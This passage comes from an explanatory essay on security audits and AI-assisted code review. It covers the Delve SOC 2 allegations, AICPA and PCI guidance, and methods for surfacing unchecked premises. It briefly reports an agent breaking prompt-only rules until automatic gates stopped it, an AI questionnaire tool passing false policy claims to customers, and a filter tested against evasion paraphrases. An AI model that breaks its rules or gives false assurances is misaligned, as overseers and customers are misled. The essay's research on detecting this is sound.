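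The meaning of the drafts is more disputed than their existence. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive told customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports, and assured them that their reports were still valid. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders, in a video on April 3, called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

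Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. One of the founders described this as "parting ways". The removal does not establish fraud, because an investor can end a relationship for many reasons.

Clients could face consequences even if they believed their reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable when they rely on flawed certifications. Some of Delve's clients process health data, which US law protects with penalties that can include prison.

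DeepDelver's account also implicates the clients, including the writer's own employer. The employer adopted policies that staff knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. It also published a page of security measures, more than half of which, DeepDelver says, did not exist. Quite a few large customers never opened the audit report or looked at that page. By this account, the false assurance lasted until other customers asked to see the penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. The company had only run an automated scan, so it had nothing to show them, and it lost several deals while it tried to do the work properly.

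### How far AI was involved

Delve marketed its product as "AI-native", but DeepDelver calls it "practically devoid of any real AI" and mainly accuses the company of filling in templates. A script supposedly took a client's name and cloud provider from a form and inserted them into a standard report. Some rows of the spreadsheet contained test values such as "sdf", and reports appeared with "sdf" in place of the company's details. If the accusation is true, no AI model assessed the clients' security, so the reports were not the result of a model's misjudgment.

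DeepDelver describes two AI features. One, a chatbot, flagged the evidence in the platform as insufficient more than half the time. If the account is accurate, the chatbot's assessments were stricter than the auditors' but had no effect on the report.

The other feature answered the security questionnaires that large customers send before they buy. It drew on the client's policies, many of which were Delve's standard texts. A policy might state that the company regularly practises restoring its backups. The software would then give this as an answer, although by DeepDelver's account the company had never done it. As with the out-of-date README, the document was inaccurate, but here the false statement went straight to the customer.

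To show that its AI works, Delve cites DeepDelver's own estimate that the feature answered about 70% of one questionnaire. But that estimate doesn't measure how many of the answers were correct. DeepDelver says that dozens of them repeated false claims from the policies, and admits that the company kept quiet about this to win the sale.

### Who answers for the conclusion

The AICPA's 2026 response targeted auditors who rely too heavily on outside platforms. It doesn't name Delve, and it covers software platforms generally, not AI in particular. In the Journal of Accountancy article *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA vice president Carl Mayes says that "regardless of the tools used, CPAs must remain competent, objective, independent". The CPA therefore remains responsible for the conclusion, whether a person, a template or a language model wrote the first draft.

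The AICPA enforces this partly through peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm examine its work. In May 2026, the AICPA alerted reviewers to SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such engagements can be "nonconforming", meaning they fail to meet professional standards in some material way. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or have outsiders check its completed work.

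The alert also warns that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look reasonable on its own, much as a function can look secure in isolation. Reviewers who suspect a problem may select about five engagements from different partners and compare the reports. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these peer reviews early and help them choose which engagements to examine.

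Business ties between auditors and vendors are a separate concern. AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) warns that they can significantly threaten compliance with the profession's code of conduct. An auditor who gets most of their clients from one platform has a reason not to disappoint it. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, says a CPA can also be liable for false claims that someone else makes on the CPA's behalf.

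The payment card industry has rules that deal with AI directly. Companies that handle card data have to meet its security standards, and qualified assessors check whether they do. PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) lets assessors use AI to examine source code, configurations and logs, to prepare working papers and to suggest wording for the final report. AI should not:

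- decide whether a company meets any individual requirement, or make the final judgment in a report;
- interpret complex requirements or issues that depend on context;
- authorise the release of findings or reports;
- carry out inspections or on-site evaluations.

The guidelines hold the lead assessor and the assessor's company responsible, because AI is a tool and "cannot be held responsible". If the AI's output is poor, the assessor and the company can expect to bear the consequences. They also have to tell the client how they will use AI and get consent before giving it the client's data.

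Under these rules, AI may not decide whether a company complies, but it may suggest wording for the compliance status section. An assessor who starts from a fluent draft stating that a requirement is met could check mainly what the draft mentions, as the experts did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment. The guidelines try to prevent this by requiring assessors to compare the draft with the raw data. They also require a qualified person who did not build the AI tool to validate its accuracy.

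The PCI Security Standards Council lists incorrect assumptions among the errors that AI can introduce. Comparing a draft with the raw data will catch many of them, such as a claim that a setting is on when the configuration file shows it's off. The comparison won't catch an assumption about something missing from the data, such as the mobile app's route when the assessor has only the file function's repository.

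Another rule helps more with that problem. When a company uses its own AI tools to monitor compliance, the assessor cannot rely on the tools' findings and has to take independent samples, examine systems and interview people. If the company's AI reports that every file request goes through the permission check, the assessor could ask the mobile app's developers how it fetches files. The developers would probably mention the second route, since they have no reason to consider it secret.

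## How reviewers can bring unchecked premises into the open

An assessor will ask the mobile app's developers how they fetch files only if something prompts the question, and a report of "no issues found" doesn't prompt it. Researchers, standards bodies and security teams have published several practices that prompt such questions. Roughly in the order a reviewer would use them, they start with writing down the premises and end with testing them on a running system. Experiments support a few of these practices, while others rest on experience or on cases that went wrong without them.

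### Write the premises down

Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling, suggests recording the assumption, the impact if it is wrong, who to talk to about it, and who is following up. Here is an example record for the file function, with invented teams and names.

| Assumption | Impact if wrong | Who to talk to | Who is following up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request reaches the function through the service in front | Anyone who finds another route can read any file | The network team, and every team whose software fetches files | Priya, by Friday |
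| The service correctly establishes who is asking | An attacker can pose as another user and read that user's files | The login team | Tomas, by Friday |
| The service confirms that this person may read this file | A user can change 4182 to 4183 and read a stranger's file | The service's developers | Priya, by Friday |

The last two columns matter most, because a typical assumption from the STRIDE study, such as "Passwords are encrypted", comes without a person to ask or anyone responsible for asking. Once Priya has to contact every team whose software fetches files, she will probably find out about the mobile app's route quickly. Shostack also recommends tracking these checks in the same system as bugs, where an unchecked assumption stays open like any other unfinished task.

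Filling in the first column is the hard part. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack warns that assumptions can be difficult to list at the start, and begins instead with the question "What are we working on?" For the file function, that means finding out what calls it before asking which assumptions those callers depend on.

Language models can help reviewers list assumptions. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) studied code that models write from vague requests. Wu counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a meaningfully different choice would also have satisfied the request. For example, if a request for a login system doesn't specify how to store passwords, a model may choose MD5, which is too weak for the purpose.

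Wu's benchmark contains 180 short tasks with 676 such assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score of 0.82 when it only had to name the right category of assumption, but 0.66 when it also had to identify the actual decision. Only five of the assumptions concerned security, and the individual models scored about 0.5 on those. These models are well behind today's, and five cases are too few to conclude much about security.

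In early tests on 30 tasks, models' scores varied with how Wu worded the question. They scored 0.37 when asked what they would want to clarify before coding, 0.41 when asked to list assumptions, and 0.59 when they first reasoned about the decisions already present in the code. A reviewer would probably learn more by asking "What does this code take for granted?" than "What else would you like to know?"

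Two developers each spent about four hours, or roughly two minutes per assumption, checking whether the code really made 111 of the assumptions, and agreed that it made 110 of them. Finding out whether an assumption is true of a company's systems can take much longer.

### State what is out of scope, and why

Since 2003, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has required authors to state in each protocol document "which attacks are out of scope (and why!)" (Rescorla and Korver, 2003, RFC 3552). Authors must also describe the attacks that the protocol prevents and those it doesn't. They must consider at least eavesdropping, replayed messages, inserted, deleted or altered messages, and attackers who sit between the two sides, and they must identify possible denial-of-service attacks.

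The reason for an exclusion is often a premise that somebody can check. A reader who sees only "Denial of service is out of scope" learns just that nobody looked at it. If the author adds "because another system limits traffic", the reader can find out whether that system exists.

Several of the rules would also suit an AI review. For example, authors whose protocol runs on top of another secure one must specify which protections they expect from it. By that standard, "the service in front handles security" is too vague for the file function, because the service might only check for a valid login.

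Authors also have to discuss what happens when a protocol runs on the open internet without firewalls, even if only to justify leaving that case out. Rescorla and Korver give three reasons: people often move protocols designed for closed networks onto the internet, networks that look isolated may not be, and some of the most serious attackers are insiders. They also ask for particular care where compromising one system would compromise a whole protocol, as happened with Kelp's only verifier.

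Their sample text is refreshingly frank. It says that certain limits on password guessing work "only to the extent that attackers are impatient".

RFC 3552 draws on its authors' experience and doesn't measure whether such statements prevent vulnerabilities. But they take only a few paragraphs to write, and an AI tool with fixed exclusions, such as Anthropic's review command, could print them automatically.

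### Mark what nobody has checked

Readers can easily mistake the premises in a report for findings. A reviewer can prevent this by marking each premise as checked, unchecked, or not checkable from the material supplied. The reviewer may only need to open another file to check an unchecked premise, but if the premise isn't checkable, somebody has to supply more material or ask the people who run the system.

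Safety engineers have a more developed version of this practice. For systems such as medical devices and autonomous vehicles, they write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects safety claims to evidence. A "defeater" is a reason that a claim might fail. *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) gives the example of a claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for its mission. One defeater is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate. Similarly, a security review might claim that every request for a file passes through the service in front. A defeater for that claim is that another team may have added a route around the service.

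Gohar and Lutz asked GPT-3.5 to find defeaters for claims about the drone's battery and about the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams. Human analysts had already found 123. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched over a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including possible bird attacks.

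However, the defeaters GPT-3.5 missed tended to challenge implicit assumptions. One claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not. The model is far out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The pattern is still worth testing for, because security reviews need these defeaters most.

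Experts also disagree about which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of AI-generated defeaters. For a car's cruise control, the experts scored each defeater's rationale from 0 to 2 and gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases (56%). Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. That figure is high because the experts rarely gave a 0, so the result doesn't mean they were guessing. But it suggests that two reviewers could choose quite different doubts to pursue.

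Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier to make such ratings more consistent. It learned from defeaters that the experts agreed on, so its consistency is weak evidence that it rates the disputed ones correctly.

A written rationale at least lets a later reviewer see why someone dismissed a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 46 papers to propose 16 criteria for documenting such doubts, or "defeaters". A card should show who raised the doubt, which version of the system it concerned, where it applies, what risk remains, and what should cause someone to reconsider it. Meeting all 16 criteria for every premise would take a lot of paperwork. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but not yet in a study with users. The trigger for reconsidering is probably the most useful addition to Shostack's four fields. For Kelp, it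 could have been "any change to the number of required verifiers".

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI reviewers mix premises with findings. Two security experts read four models' explanations of 64 pairs of vulnerable and fixed C functions. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of the answers relied on claims about other functions or project conventions that the model could not verify. Claude Sonnet 5 cleared one function on the premise that its caller always supplies a valid value, which it called "an accepted kernel convention". The premise might be true, but the model hadn't seen the relevant code.

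The tool VERA has the model fill in a structured record, with assumptions about other functions in separate fields. It then runs eight checks on the record. Five use ordinary programs, two use language models, and one uses both. If the record depends on missing code, VERA can issue a "missing context" warning, which is close to "not checkable". If the model treats an unsupported assumption as an established fact, VERA reports an error.

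Hu and colleagues report that VERA exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that models missed when they judged free-form explanations. They also found that flawed reasoning was as common behind correct verdicts as behind incorrect ones, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its premises are sound. VERA works on memory and resource errors in C and C++, where a program can extract much of what the record should contain. Doing the same for a permission check that belongs in another service would be harder.

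Labels can also make a model perform worse. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each maths question before responding, as one to answer, ask about or reject. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. A team should test a new report format before relying on it, though a result from one prompt on one small model isn't a reason to give up on labels.

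### Check claims separately from the verdict

Checking each claim in a separate call made deepseek-chat less likely to accept false assurances, but instructions in the review prompt did not do this reliably. In Liu and Gao's tests of this check, the model confirmed 90% of true assurances and refuted 2%, and it wrongly confirmed 10% of false ones. It did much worse with true concerns, rejecting 45% of them.

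The method doubles the number of calls, although the checking call is short. If money is tight, Liu and Gao's results suggest checking assurances first, because most models they tested already examined alarms more closely. The checking model would also need the code of other systems to check premises about them.

Asking a second model whether the finished review looks sound is a poor way to find unchecked premises. Madiraju gave four models worked solutions to maths problems and asked whether the answer followed. The models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions that had a necessary step deleted. This is partly defensible, since a reader can sometimes infer the missing step. But the largest model was much better at noticing something out of place than something missing. It flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact and only 5% of those with a deleted step.

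A security review may miss something that calls the function under review, such as a mobile app. Comparing the review with a list of everything that calls the function is more likely to reveal this gap than asking for a general opinion.

### Enforce what a machine can enforce

CryptoProver's agent broke rules that existed only in its prompt until automatic gates enforced them. Automatic enforcement can also work for reports. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes a tool that accepts a model's output only if it follows a fixed format, with separate places for confirmed evidence, conditional impact, remediation and limitations. A filter also rejects certain overclaims in English and Indonesian, such as a statement that someone has verified an attack. Tests with 57 paraphrases written to evade the filter left seven documented gaps.

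These checks take little effort, but they cover only the form of the report. Even if a program requires the model to write something under "limitations", the model can still leave out the most important limitation.

Sometimes a team can enforce the premise. The company that owns the file function could have configured its network to accept requests to the function only from the service in front of it. The mobile app's new route would then have failed the first time its developer tried it, and the developer would have had to ask why. LayerZero did something similar when it stopped letting its verifier be the only signer.

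This takes engineering work and may occasionally block a legitimate request. It also creates a new premise, that the network setting is on and works correctly. But Priya can check one setting more easily than she can find every program that might ever request a file.

### Publish the verification boundary

Kobeissi's findings about libcrux are a reason to publish exactly which code the proofs cover and whether anyone has run those proofs. The statement can be short. For lean-zip, it might read: "We proved that decompression reverses compression for data under a gigabyte. We proved nothing about the archive parser, and we trust the Lean runtime." This would have included both places where the blogger's agent found bugs.

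An AI review also has a boundary, which includes the files and version that the model read, the kinds of problem that its instructions excluded, and any statements that it accepted from a README. This boundary belongs next to the verdict, not in a separate document like Windows 2000's conditions. The main drawback may be that a vendor that discloses its boundary loses sales to one that doesn't, because "verified, except for the parser" is a less attractive label than "verified".

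### Have a person test the findings

GitHub Security Lab, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other people's software, combines AI agents with human checks. Peter Stöckli, a researcher on the team, describes its approach in *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, an interview with Zorz (2026).

Before looking for vulnerabilities, the agents list the software's components, the points where data or requests can enter, and everything users can do. For most of these, they also record what the developers intended. A function that runs commands may be the purpose of a library. It is a vulnerability if running commands is an unintended side effect, and an attacker can exploit it only if untrusted data can reach it. The researchers rarely discard this model of the software, but they sometimes add information from other sources.

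This would help with the cookie report that defnull received, because the agents would have to determine whether untrusted data can reach pickle. It would also help with the file function, since a list of entry points might include the mobile app's route if the agents can access the right repository.

A researcher then validates every report before sending it. Each report includes a demonstration of the problem and its impact, and the researchers usually send it from their own accounts so that maintainers can ask them questions. They also help write and test the fix. Stöckli says maintainers fix 95% of the problems the team reports, and thinks this way of working contributes to that rate.

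That rate is impressive, but it covers only the problems that the team found and chose to report, so it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the agents missed because of a false premise. The process also takes a researcher's time on every report, which GitHub accepts so that maintainers don't have to sort through false alarms.

A demonstration in a test environment may still differ from what happens in a particular company's systems. For the file function, a tester could create two accounts on a realistic copy of those systems, log in to one, and request a file belonging to the other, first through the website and then through the app. This tests requirement R directly, so it can reveal a false premise that nobody has written down. But it can't rule out access through a route the tester doesn't know about, which is why the list of entry points comes first.

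### Two reports on the same function

Suppose an AI model reviews the file function and the README beside it. It finds no error in the code. One report might read:

> No issues found.

Another might read:

Reviewers can bring unchecked premises into the open by listing them with the verdict. Suppose a reviewer is asked who can read files, and examines the current version of the file function and its README, but not the service in front of the function, the mobile app or the network settings. The reviewer also excludes denial of service, because the request was about who can read files. The function returns the file with the given identifier without checking who is asking, so the reviewer calls it secure if three premises are true: (1) every request comes through the service in front, (2) the service correctly establishes who is asking, and (3) the service confirms that this person may read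 this file. The reviewer has checked the first premise for this repository, which contains no other caller, but cannot check it for other repositories. The second and third cannot be checked from the material supplied, because the README states the third but the service's code is elsewhere. The reviewer adds that the verdict would change if there were another route to the function or if the service checked only for a valid login. Identifiers are sequential, so either would let users read strangers' files. The next step is to ask the network team for every route to the function, and the service's developers where they check permissions.

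Both reports are based on the same reading of the code. The first gives a developer no reason to do anything, but a developer who knows about the mobile app can see the problem immediately from the second. The second report isn't a false alarm, because it doesn't claim that the function is vulnerable.

If the function belonged to a program that runs on one person's laptop and opens only that person's files, the second report could be nearly as short as the first, because it would need to say only that nobody else can call the function.

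The longer report loses most of its value if the approval software ignores its conditions, as GitHub's does with comments on a Copilot approval. To enforce the conditions, a team would have to withhold approval until someone answered the two questions.

### Lists that nobody reads

One objection to listing every assumption is that people skip long lists. Wu's benchmark has about 3.8 assumptions for every 11 lines of code. At that rate, a change of 1,000 lines would contain about 350, and at two minutes each, a developer would need nearly 12 hours just to confirm that the list was accurate. Larger programs may not have as many assumptions per line, but even a tenth as many would be too many for most approval comments.

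Most unchecked premises don't need to be in the report. Wu's assumptions are largely about things like what a function returns when it finds nothing, and few of those would affect a security verdict. The second report lists three premises because each could reverse its conclusion. It leaves out the compiler because almost no reader would do anything about it, even though a malicious compiler could also expose the files. A good way to choose which premises to list is to ask OpenZeppelin's question about the worst outcome and roughly estimate how likely each premise is to be false. A reviewer who lists every conceivable doubt burdens readers in much the same way as one who raises too many false alarms.

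Long instructions can have a similar effect on models. Stöckli says it is now possible to "overprompt" a model and limit its creativity, so the team compares prompts and discards instructions that don't help. A company that adds a new rule after every incident may end up with a reviewer that looks for little beyond what those rules cover.

### Premises that models list but don't use

A model can also identify a gap and then ignore it, as the AI audit did with Kelp's undisclosed verifiers. Madiraju tested something similar by adding unsupported statements to maths problems. One problem gave no prices. When Madiraju added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When Madiraju added that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated a total of $42 without comment.

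Across four models, statements that supplied a usable number made the models 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say they couldn't answer. Madiraju points out that this can be reasonable, because nobody had told the models to reject new information in a question and people normally accept what a questioner stipulates. But a README can also supply a security reviewer with a usable premise. The model might report that it can't see the service if the README doesn't mention it, but call the function secure if the README says the service checks permissions.

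A model that voices doubt about a premise may still accept it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) examined 240 answers in which two models had supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning.

The verdict therefore has to depend on the marks. VERA already compares a model's conclusion with its own record and reports a contradiction as an error, for example if the record identifies a vulnerability and the conclusion is "safe". But it treats missing context as a warning, which can leave the verdict unchanged. That would be too lenient for the file function, because the record supports at most a verdict of "secure if" while the third premise is unconfirmed.

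### Premises that belong to the owner

Some gaps have no correct answer for a model to find because they are the company's decisions, such as whether managers may read their staff's payslips. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) trained models to stop and ask when a problem lacked a necessary premise, which greatly improved their detection of missing premises and their final answers. In the experiments, however, the correct premise was always available once the model asked. According to the study, real users may refuse to answer or be unsure, and in many open-ended tasks the missing premises are "subjective goals and trade-offs".

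*HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) describes a tool that looks for hidden assumptions in written requirements, such as what "securely" means in "Patient data shall be stored securely". The tool suggests possible meanings, and a human analyst must confirm or edit one before it rewrites the requirement. In a human evaluation, 81% of the assumptions it reported were correct. It found 78% of the assumptions it should have found, so an analyst who considered only its suggestions would miss about one in five.

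Owners can decide what the rules should be, but they can be mistaken about whether their systems follow them. For example, a reviewer should accept a company's decision that only the recipient may read a payslip, but should still ask to see the check if the company says the service in front already enforces this.
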